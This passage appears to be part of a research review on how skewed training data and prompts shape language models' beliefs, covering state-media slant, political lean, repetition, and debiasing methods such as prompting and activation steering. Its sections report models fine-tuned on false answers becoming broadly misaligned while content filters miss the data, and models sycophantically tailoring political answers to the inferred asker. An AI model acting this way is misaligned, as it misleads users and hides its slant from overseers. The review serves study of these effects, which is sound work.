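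In the first corpus, the model predicted true answers for an agent that had been truthful elsewhere and false answers for one that had been untruthful. In the second, it showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers for the most truthful agent, apparently because the most similar agent was wrong about the fourth operator. The share of true equations differed slightly between the two corpora, and real documents are rarely labeled so clearly. But the result fits the biographies experiment, because in both the model's answer depended on which sources tended to agree.

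The quellin experiment uses matched documents to remove these cues and isolate the effect of the share. In a real corpus, the false side may be full of spelling mistakes or look like a medical journal. The effect of a real 75% skew could therefore be smaller or larger than a matched experiment suggests.

### How often different numbers appear

A corpus can also be skewed without favouring any claim. For example, small sums of money appear in text more often than large ones, which might affect how a model treats money. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested this with Arithmetic-GPT, a model with 10 million parameters. They trained it on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, with no words and no examples of human decisions.

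A rational person would use these equations to compare gambles or delayed payments. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The present value of a delayed payment is the payment multiplied by *d* to the power *t*, where *t* is the delay and *d* is a discount factor below 1.

One version of the training set used realistic frequencies. Probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, as they do in English phrases such as "almost certain", and small values were much more common than large ones, as in payments from UK bank accounts. Another version made all probabilities and values equally common. Two more versions scrambled the signs of the answers.

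Zhu and colleagues then fed the model the calculation behind each choice in four studies of people and recorded its internal state. They fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from these states. The table shows the percentage of the variation in human choices that each model explained:

| Model | Risky choices, study 1 | Risky choices, study 2 | Delayed choices, study 1 | Delayed choices, study 2 |
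|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic frequencies | 70.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 | 95.5 |
| Equal frequencies | 69.3 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 96.1 |
| Realistic, signs scrambled | 61.4 | 33.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Equal, signs scrambled | 57.5 | 37.9 | 59.8 | 81.1 |
| Untrained model | 21.0 | 28.4 | 10.8 | 21.1 |
| Standard psychological theory | 51.5 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 36.1 |

Realistic frequencies improved the fit by 1.5 to 3.8 points in three studies and slightly reduced it in the fourth. Learning correct arithmetic made a far larger difference. The comparison with psychological theories is less fair, because the theories have only a few adjustable numbers, while the regression has hundreds.

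The frequencies mattered more for how the model represented numbers. Zhu and colleagues compressed its internal states into one dimension and plotted them against the numbers they represented. With realistic frequencies, the curves resembled those psychologists infer from human choices. For example, mid-range probabilities lay close together, and losses produced a steeper curve than gains. The other training sets gave less human-like curves.

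Arithmetic-GPT never chose between gambles. The experiment therefore shows that number frequencies can affect a model's internal representations in a way that resembles human bias, but not that they bias its decisions. A direct test would use the same two sets of frequencies to train a model that can also make choices.

### Repeated text

Repetition adds documents to one side without adding evidence. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue that models do not correct for this. The term "metacognitive myopia" comes from research on people, who can be good at using the information in front of them but poor at asking where it came from. Scholten and colleagues argue that ordinary training has the same weakness, because every passage changes the weights whether it is original, copied or known to be false. They compare this to Wittgenstein's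 example of someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that its report is true.

They illustrate the problem with a debate about military spending, in which three corpora contain some of the same arguments:

| Arguments about raising spending | In all three corpora | In one corpus only | Different arguments | Total appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Against | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

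If a dataset contains more distinct arguments against raising spending but repeats the arguments in favour often enough, a model that learns from every appearance will be trained on more examples in favour. Scholten and colleagues expect popularity to cause a similar problem. An outdated theory might still dominate a model's answers because decades of textbooks outnumber the recent papers that refute it.

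Scholten and colleagues offer a theory without a new experiment, and its strongest form conflicts with the evidence on style and source. Models learn to discount some kinds of text when other documents give them a reason to. Exact repetition also has limits, since Slocum and colleagues implanted an implausible claim more successfully with varied documents than with repeated ones. But the varied documents all restated the same claim, so they added no independent evidence. Their success therefore supports the theory for rewritten copies, which matter most because they are much harder for developers to remove from a corpus than exact ones. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of online news articles are original.

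The quellin experiment could test the theory directly. If ten independent laboratory tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4:1, all indicate that quellin slows rusting, the odds that it does should rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Ten articles about one test justify only a factor of 4. An experimenter could train one model on a thousand articles about different tests and another on a thousand articles about the same test. If both models acquired the same slant, repetition would have had the same effect in training as independent evidence.

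### Errors that the text calls errors

Much of the text about human bias describes it as a mistake. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) examines whether that warning helps. The study put the relevant text in the prompt for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both since overtaken by newer models. It did no training, so its results apply to training data only by analogy.

Yechiam and Tarabeih offered each model a series of coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose a varying amount. They estimated loss aversion from the largest loss the model accepted and the smallest it refused. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses $5 weights losses between 6/5 and 6/4 times as heavily as gains, which averages to 1.35.

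With no text in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 1.09 for loss aversion, close to neutral. The score rose to 1.79 when the prompt contained the abstract of a review that found strong loss aversion in people. With the full paper, it was 1.52, even though the paper describes the tendency as disproportionate. With the abstract of a review that found almost no loss aversion, it was 1.04. The effect was much smaller in Qwen, which scored 1.17 with the first abstract and 1.05 with the second.

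The instructions may explain part of this. The prompts with abstracts told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it could reasonably have taken the question to be about how people behave. Another experiment, without that instruction, described invented results in which people either avoided or tolerated losses. Both models moved towards the behaviour described, almost equally whether the sample was 43 people or 10,583. But that prompt did not call the behaviour a bias, so the study gives good evidence that models copy reported behaviour, but weaker evidence that they do so even when told it is a bias.

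Some of the copying was illogical. When a prompt said that people preferred 12 units of one invented currency to 11 of another, equally valuable one, the models favoured the first currency in later choices. But people who valued the two currencies equally would also choose 12 units over 11.

If training has a similar effect, textbooks about loss aversion could make a model more loss-averse. An experimenter could test this by training models on two sets of documents that describe the same behaviour, only one of which calls it a mistake. That warning should come before the description in some documents and after it in others, since its position may affect what the model learns.

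### Training a model against what it already believes

A model may also learn to state a claim without coming to treat it as true. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that this can have side effects on subjects far from the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the lowest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest.

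The researchers then asked the trained models unrelated questions and measured how often the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what developers want. For models trained on maths, the rate rose from 4% at the mildest level of wrongness to more than 60% at the highest. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had found the training answers less believable. The trained models gave false answers to open-ended questions but still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers in multiple-choice questions.

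Training on a single false fact produced a similar pattern. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues created two kinds of training data for each of twelve false facts. They generated one by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the other by describing to it a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The training data contained the resulting questions and answers but not these prompts. Models trained on either kind learned to state the false fact, but the coherent version caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts.

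The difference seems to depend on whether the model still represented the true fact as true. A classifier measured this from the model's internal state, and its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment in the first kind of data, excluding an outlier about Pluto. This does not prove that the conflict caused the misalignment, since the two kinds of data also differed in wording. Two filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, so neither would have given much warning.

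These results complicate experiments that use real disputes. A skewed training set that contradicts what the model knows may change its answers without changing what it represents as true, and may also alter its behaviour on other subjects. Invented subjects avoid most of this problem. With coherent text, however, the model is more likely to adopt the false claim and less likely to show the misalignment that would reveal it. All of these experiments used light fine-tuning on questions and answers, so continued pretraining on documents may work differently.

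### What is true and what sounds true

Some true statements sound false because they clash with familiar patterns. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models learn to distinguish what is true from what sounds true as pretraining proceeds. Their prompts began with easy examples, such as a true statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and a false one that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were harder, such as the true but wrong-sounding claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do well on the examples and badly on the test claims.

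On this test, checkpoints of the open OLMo3 models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility throughout pretraining. Other tests in the study showed that such changes can be abrupt. In one, the answers to the example sums happened to run 1, 2, 3, so the model could either solve the next sum or just continue the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard tests were stable throughout pretraining.

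Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of answering compete for limited space in the model, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. They ruled out some simpler explanations. One further training step barely changed the answers, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. But the documents were in random order, so every stretch had roughly the same mixture. If the text caused the changes, small differences between samples of one corpus were enough to cause them.

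This adds a source of variation besides the seed to experiments on skewed data. A model that seems to follow the majority claim at the end of training might not have followed it a few billion tokens earlier. Experimenters should therefore test several neighbouring checkpoints from each run and check that the effect of the skew is larger than the variation between checkpoints.

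## Skew in real training data: political text and state media

Researchers who build their own training sets know how skewed those sets are. But a real corpus mixes one-sided text with everything else on the web, and outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial chatbot without that text. To trace a natural skew, they have to look for the text in an open corpus, check whether commercial models seem to have seen it, train a smaller model on it, and test whether commercial models show the same effect.

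The most complete example is Waight, Yang and colleagues' 2026 study of Chinese state media, *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They measured slant (how favourable models' answers were to the Chinese government), not how models weigh evidence, so their results cannot show confirmation bias in the strict sense.

### Finding state text in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of "state-coordinated" text. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. Both party and commercial newspapers printed these articles. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

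They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus taken from the web. They measured overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions), and counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

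About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and was highest for those about full meetings of the party's Central Committee. The rate for documents about football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

The study reports that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. But this compares state text found anywhere on the web with Wikipedia text found only on Wikipedia's own site. In a fairer comparison, where the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was 12 times as common.

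Copies matter because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched another web corpus by site address and found that state outlets' own sites supplied 0.2% of its Chinese pages. The two studies used different corpora and lists of sources, but the gap suggests that searching by address misses most state text.

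A match rate does not measure the skew level, which is the share of documents on a question that favour the government. A matching document may be neutral, and one that does not match may be full of praise for the government. The true skew could be much larger than the match rate, especially where censors have removed criticism.

### Checking whether commercial models have seen it

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete phrases from memory. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted a completion as memorised if it nearly matched the real ending.

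The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were harder to guess, even though official language is formulaic. In a sample of the corpus, 6% of the state openings had only one ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings. The models had therefore probably seen the state phrases in training rather than guessed the endings, though this doesn't show how much such text they had seen or whether it affected their answers.

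### Training a model on state news

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of text:

- scripted news;
- unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
- general Chinese web text of similar length, without documents that resembled state-coordinated text.

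They saved each copy after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and gave all the saved versions the same instruction tuning, mostly in English. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model, which had received the same instruction tuning, and judged which was more favourable to China. If it chose the further-trained version's answer 50% of the time, that would mean no difference.

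After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate above 50%, but by less. (The study shows those two curves only as a graph.) Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What differs | More favourable to China |
|---|---|---|
| General web text against no further training | Any additional Chinese text | Web text |
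| Scripted news against general web text | Government scripting, but also topic and style | Scripted news |
| Scripted news against unscripted state news | Mainly government scripting | Scripted news |

The first comparison shows that part of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. The third comparison is the best evidence that scripting has an effect. It probably understates the influence of state control overall, because the government also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles. The matching was loose, with topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may also have contained more about national leaders. A fourth copy, trained on independent Chinese-language news about the same events, would separate the effect of state control from that of training on political news in Chinese.

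The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the differences could be. The original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The answers did not follow this order on every question. The web-text and unscripted-news models both described China's local elections as fair and just, but the unscripted-news model also listed several problems.

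The curve gives little information about small doses, because the earliest saved version already had a rate of 80%, three-fifths of the way from no difference (50%) to the maximum of 100%. The amount of text in each dose is also uncertain. Each matched collection had 41,517 articles but supplied 64,000 training examples, so the examples were probably stretches of text of up to 512 tokens rather than whole articles. If so, 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens. Every example used to train a given copy came from the same kind of text, so the doses differ in the amount of text, not in how skewed it is.

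The 80% figure also doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became, since a slightly warmer tone in four answers out of five would produce the same figure. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The result held with a lighter form of training and with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the error bars cover only variation between questions, not between seeds.

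The effect could well be smaller in a commercial model. The state news was the last Chinese text the model learned from, which probably increased its influence. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the instruction-tuning examples into Chinese, and commercial developers presumably do some of their fine-tuning in Chinese.

The 80% figure could come entirely from a new starting view. Testing whether these models also have confirmation bias would require matched evidence, as in the quellin experiment.

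### Asking commercial models in two languages

Apart from simplified Chinese, in which the articles were written, the training affected answers most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many of its characters. The effect was weaker in English. If state media have influenced commercial models in the same way, those models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

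Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked each question in both languages, then translated the answers so that both were in the same language. Nine people who did not know which prompt had produced which answer chose the more favourable one. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries, so the model was not just more positive about everything in Chinese.

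With language models as judges, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The researchers repeated the test with 822 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all about Xi or the Communist Party. Again, every model was more favourable in Chinese.

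### Comparing 37 countries

If state control of the media is the cause, the pattern should also appear outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that other countries' media would have little influence on text in that language. They asked models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The answer in the national language was more often the more favourable of the two in countries with less press freedom. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, the rate for Claude 3 Sonnet was 75% in countries with the least press freedom and 54% in those with the most.

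The correlation could have other causes, since countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth, how much text they put online and how freely people write about politics. A more direct test would replace the press freedom index with the amount of state media in each language, which Li and colleagues have measured. They collected 118 million state media pages in 114 languages and labelled each outlet as controlled or independent. State media supplied 8.3% of the pages in Turkmen, mostly from controlled outlets, and 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk, all from independent ones. If control matters more than volume, models should favour the government in Turkmen but not in Nynorsk.

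The mix can change quickly. In the same data, controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, with each outlet classified by its 2025 label in every year. The last sharp rise came mainly from independent outlets opting out of web crawling, not from more controlled content. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the change may have had little effect on models' English answers.

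Li and colleagues also put state media articles in the prompt and asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media supplied the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. This shows that models accept such documents as evidence, but not whether a document's slant affects how readily they accept it.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

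The original tests of commercial models ran from 2023 to early 2025. In 2026 Messing, who co-wrote the study, led a repeat on then-current models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across the countries, the less press freedom there was, the more a model tended to favour the government in the national language (a correlation of −0.89).

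Comparisons with the older results are uncertain because the method changed. As the companion page *Cross-National Audit* explains, the repeat left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study kept those questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the models' scores are based on different sets of questions.

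Messing also reports that newer models memorised far more of the state phrases. Part of the increase may come from the new test procedure, which *Memorization Evidence* describes. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. A match anywhere in the answer counted, so longer answers had more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones in the same model avoids this problem, and the rate for state phrases was still at least as high as the rate for ordinary ones.

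DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a limit of the two-language method. It was strongly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and ranked first among nine models in each. A model that is equally slanted in both languages would show no gap, however strong the slant.

### Could something other than state media explain the gap?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people write more warmly about their own country, even without a government script. The training experiment suggests this is partly right, because general Chinese web text also made Llama more favourable. But it cannot easily explain why scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics. It also predicts that models will be more favourable in the national language of countries with a free press, but there they showed little difference between languages or were sometimes less favourable in the national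 one.

English text could also create the gap. If English-language newspapers criticise Turkmenistan more than Denmark, a model will look more favourable to Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen than in English, even if Turkmen text is neutral. Waight and colleagues checked this by replacing English with Spanish and then Chinese, and found much the same pattern, except in Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. English text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though writers in several languages may criticise the same governments.

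The effect of censorship is harder to separate from that of state media, because censorship removes criticism from the web without adding text that a search could match. Censorship is still a form of state control, so it fits the study's broad claim. But if it contributes to the slant, removing scripted articles from a corpus would leave much of the slant in place.

There is good evidence that state-scripted text can make a model more favourable to the state, because the researchers changed the text and measured the result. Such text probably also contributes to the slant of commercial models, but this is less certain, and nobody outside the companies can say how much it contributes. Measuring that would require training the same large model with and without the text.

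### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, first released in September 2025 and later revised, covers a more familiar kind of political skew. Its researchers sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six open datasets and had language models label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured how closely the stances in each dataset matched those of a model trained on it:

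| Dataset | Model and stage | Left | Right | Left as share of both | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 62% | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 69% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 72% | 0.66 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 86% | 0.96 |
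| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 82% | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents were more common in every dataset. The imbalance was largest in the fine-tuning data, although those sets contained less political text overall.

The exact ratios depend on how accurate the labels are. On news articles that people had already rated, the labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which would make the measured skew too small. Neutral documents mislabelled as political could distort the skew in either direction, and even a low error rate would matter because most documents are neutral. If the models labelled just 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of Dolma 3's left-leaning total. The direction of the skew is more certain, because counting articles by the known leaning of their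 news outlet also showed more left-leaning text in the three pretraining sets checked.

For the correlations, the researchers divided politics into eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. A dataset's stance on an issue is

(documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)

They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting guides. Each statement appeared in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times. The correlation averaged 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

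### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon 2, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

A bigger problem is that the datasets are so alike. The stances in the four pretraining sets have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with its own training set, and that set correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the *other* set must be at least

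0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)) = 0.71

A model would therefore appear to match text it had never seen. The researchers chose models with non-overlapping training data, but if all the data lean the same way, that choice cannot show that each model follows its own data.

A common cause could also explain the match. If many educated English speakers favour environmental protection, their views will appear in web text, example conversations and people's ratings of answers. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same directions as its later versions, which suggests that fine-tuning does not fully explain the lean. But base models answered less consistently, and only OLMo 3 had public data for each stage.

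Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a lean. If a dataset scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is 1, even though the model is three times as one-sided.

The researchers call the link associative, not causal. Testing for a cause would take a training experiment like the one with state news. That experiment might not show an effect, since *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found no distinct one.

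### When the answer depends on who seems to be asking

Another objection concerns the models' answers, not the training data. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that a political questionnaire partly measures how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three standard sets of political questions and collected 30,990 answers. Some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

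The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans, on the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most. In a separate test on 30 questions, the models also said which answer they thought the asker wanted:

| Stated identity of asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) | Model thinks asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
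| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative identity lowered the Democratic share by 28 to 62 percentage points, which put all six models on the Republican side. On a measure of distance from each party's answers, the shift to the right was 8.0 times as large as the shift to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already treat the default asker as someone who expects left-leaning answers. When prompted to describe that asker, the models identified a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

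Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The models started at 70% to 77%, so they had much more room to move right than left. A model asked what the asker wants to hear may give its default answer, in which case the 75% would reflect its own slant. A model could also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that models lean left under the default prompt, but their results show that the lean is not fixed across users. The objection applies to the correlations above, because those model stances also came from questionnaires that did not say who was asking. It applies less to the base models, since sycophancy seems to come largely from later training.

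Sycophancy is a weak explanation for the results of the experiment with Llama and state news. The original and further-trained models received identical questions, so any assumption about the asker should affect both, unless the training changed that assumption. Sycophancy could more easily explain the results of the two-language tests, because a question in Chinese suggests a Chinese user, and a model may give the answer such a user would be expected to like. This would still be sycophancy if the model had learned those preferences from state media. To test for it, an experimenter could state the same user identity in both languages, for example a Chinese critic of the government and then a Chinese supporter, and measure how much of the gap between languages remains.

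## Reducing bias without retraining the model

Most people who use a language model cannot change what it has learned, but they can change the prompt, which takes little effort and works with any model. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also alter the numbers it computes while it answers, though this can damage its other abilities.

### Prompts that make a model look for counterexamples

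In their rule-discovery game, Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts from research on people. Both are meant to make the model test triples that could refute its guess.

Under Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one feature of the example before each test and proposes a triple that is opposite in that respect. If the new triple still fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. Suppose the example is 10, 20, 30 and the hidden rule is "all multiples of 5":

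| Feature of the example | Opposite triple | Fits the rule? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising order | 30, 20, 10 | Yes | Order probably doesn't matter |
| All even | 15, 25, 35 | Yes | Evenness probably doesn't matter |
| All multiples of 5 | 11, 21, 31 | No | This may be the rule |

The method works best if each test changes only one feature. The triple 3, 2, 1 reverses the order but also drops the multiples of 5, so a "no" would not show which change mattered. The published prompt has no instruction to change one feature at a time, but a user could add one.

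The Dual-Goal prompt asks the model to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other triples, called MED. After seeing 10, 20, 30, the model might guess that DAX triples rise and MED triples don't. To check its guess about MED, it tries 30, 20, 10 and learns that this is DAX, which refutes both guesses. The prompt lets the model find counterexamples using the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described, because it only has to look for an example of MED and doesn't have to try to prove itself wrong.

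The study's summary says that such prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average. That matches the average over the six models with thinking mode only, with the two prompts combined. The results for each model give these averages:

| Models | Plain prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Dual-Goal hurt the five models that ran without thinking. Excluding lucky first guesses, they solved 29 of 400 games with the plain prompt, 58 with Think-in-Opposites and 18 with Dual-Goal. The models wrote only a few words per turn, which may have left too little room to work out a second rule. Think-in-Opposites did not help every model, since Qwen3-8B stayed at 6%.

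Even in the thinking models, Dual-Goal helped mainly with rules about signs, such as "all positive". These rules made up only 15 of the 80 games but almost three-quarters of the extra games solved. Success on them rose from 14% to 72%, while success on rules about number properties, such as "all prime", fell from 65% to 57%. Describing the opposite of a rule may simply prompt a model to consider negative numbers.

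In the five thinking models with token counts, Think-in-Opposites increased the text per turn by an average of 17% and Dual-Goal by 38%. The I:C ratio usually rose too, but it is a poor measure of success for Think-in-Opposites. That prompt includes an instruction to test triples that contradict the model's idea, so a higher ratio may only show that the model followed the instruction. GPT-4o solved slightly more games with Think-in-Opposites even though its ratio fell.

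Someone using a model to debug software could adapt the first prompt. If the model blames a crash on large input files, the user could tell it to find a small but otherwise similar file and check whether the program still crashes. The games did not test debugging, or views that a model had learned in training.

### Warnings and self-questioning

A simpler method is to warn the model about a bias. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested this at Kyoto University on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced. The models compared pairs of answers to a question and chose the better one. In the test of the bandwagon effect, the prompt claimed that most people preferred one answer, and then, in a second version, that most people preferred the other. The table shows how often a model followed the supposed majority both times:

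| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Give a reason for the choice | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Be aware of the bandwagon effect | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| Answer as most people would | 95.5% | 25.5% |

The last method helps human workers in some labelling tasks, but here it meant instructing the model to do exactly what the test counts as bias.

The warning worked less well for other biases. It hardly changed how often the models chose an answer by its position, which stayed at about 24% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 15% for GPT-4. This is probably because a warned model can disregard a sentence about the majority, but there is no such sentence to disregard when the order of the answers causes the bias. Presenting the answers in both orders is a better remedy. A warning also requires the user to know in advance which bias to name.

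General instructions to be careful avoid that problem but have mixed effects. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. This made answers to opinion questions depend much less on the order of the options, and improved accuracy on questions that invite stereotypes by 5.9 percentage points. But accuracy fell by 4.4 points on items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. The largest fall was 21 points, on hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for rewards that come soon.

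"Accuracy" on those items means giving the same answer with and without the biasing detail. If a warning appears in only one of the two prompts, any general effect it has on the answers will look like bias. Adding it to both prompts avoids this problem. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, also cite earlier work in which telling models to be fully rational did little to stop them projecting recent stock returns too far into the future.

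Another method is to question the answer afterwards. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, takes the question from research on human decisions and tries it on ChatGPT-4o in three cases:

- The model had matched words such as "home" and "career" with the names Sara and John along stereotyped lines. When questioned, it pointed out the stereotype.
- It had answered a question about a disorder of an invented organ as if the disorder were real. When questioned, it said that the disorder appeared to be fictional.
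- It had explained the "too much choice" effect, the idea that more options make people less likely to choose, without mentioning that a review of 50 experiments found an average effect of almost zero. When questioned, it raised the controversy.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results from three other models. These demonstrations do not measure accuracy. Because the first answer in each case had a known fault, they also cannot show whether the model would abandon a good answer. "Could you be wrong?" hints that the user has doubts, so a sycophantic model might find fault with any answer. To check this, a user can ask the question after equal numbers of right and wrong answers and count how many of each the model changes.

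Asking a model to correct an answer it has already given may do some harm. *Self-Debias* (2026) found that generic requests of this kind caused a large drop in performance. More specific guidance may do better. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five psychological methods for reducing prejudice into instructions for models. Having a model revise its answer under this guidance, with no training, was one of the two best approaches in a comparison with eleven others. The tests covered social bias, so they don't show that guided revision reduces confirmation bias.

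For now, asking the question is most useful for bringing up missing evidence that the user can then check, and it takes one extra reply. Replacing the first answer with the second is riskier. In a human experiment that Hills describes, the benefit came from combining people's first and second judgments.

### Changing a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B there are 4,096 numbers per token at each of 32 layers. Activation steering changes these numbers without changing the weights:

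1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in something that triggers or encourages the bias.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction.
4. While the model answers a new question, subtract a multiple of that direction from its activations. The multiple is the steering strength.
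5. Choose the layer and the strength on one set of questions and test them on another.

Suppose each token has only two activations, which average (5, 2) for prompts with the trigger and (3, 2) for prompts without it. The direction is the difference, (2, 0). If the activations for a new question are (6, 4), steering with a strength of 0.5 subtracts half the direction and changes them to (5, 4). The second number stays the same because its average was the same with and without the trigger.

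The calculation takes little computing power, but it requires an open model and a computer that can run it. Researchers also have to find the directions separately for each model, because those that Huang and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated.

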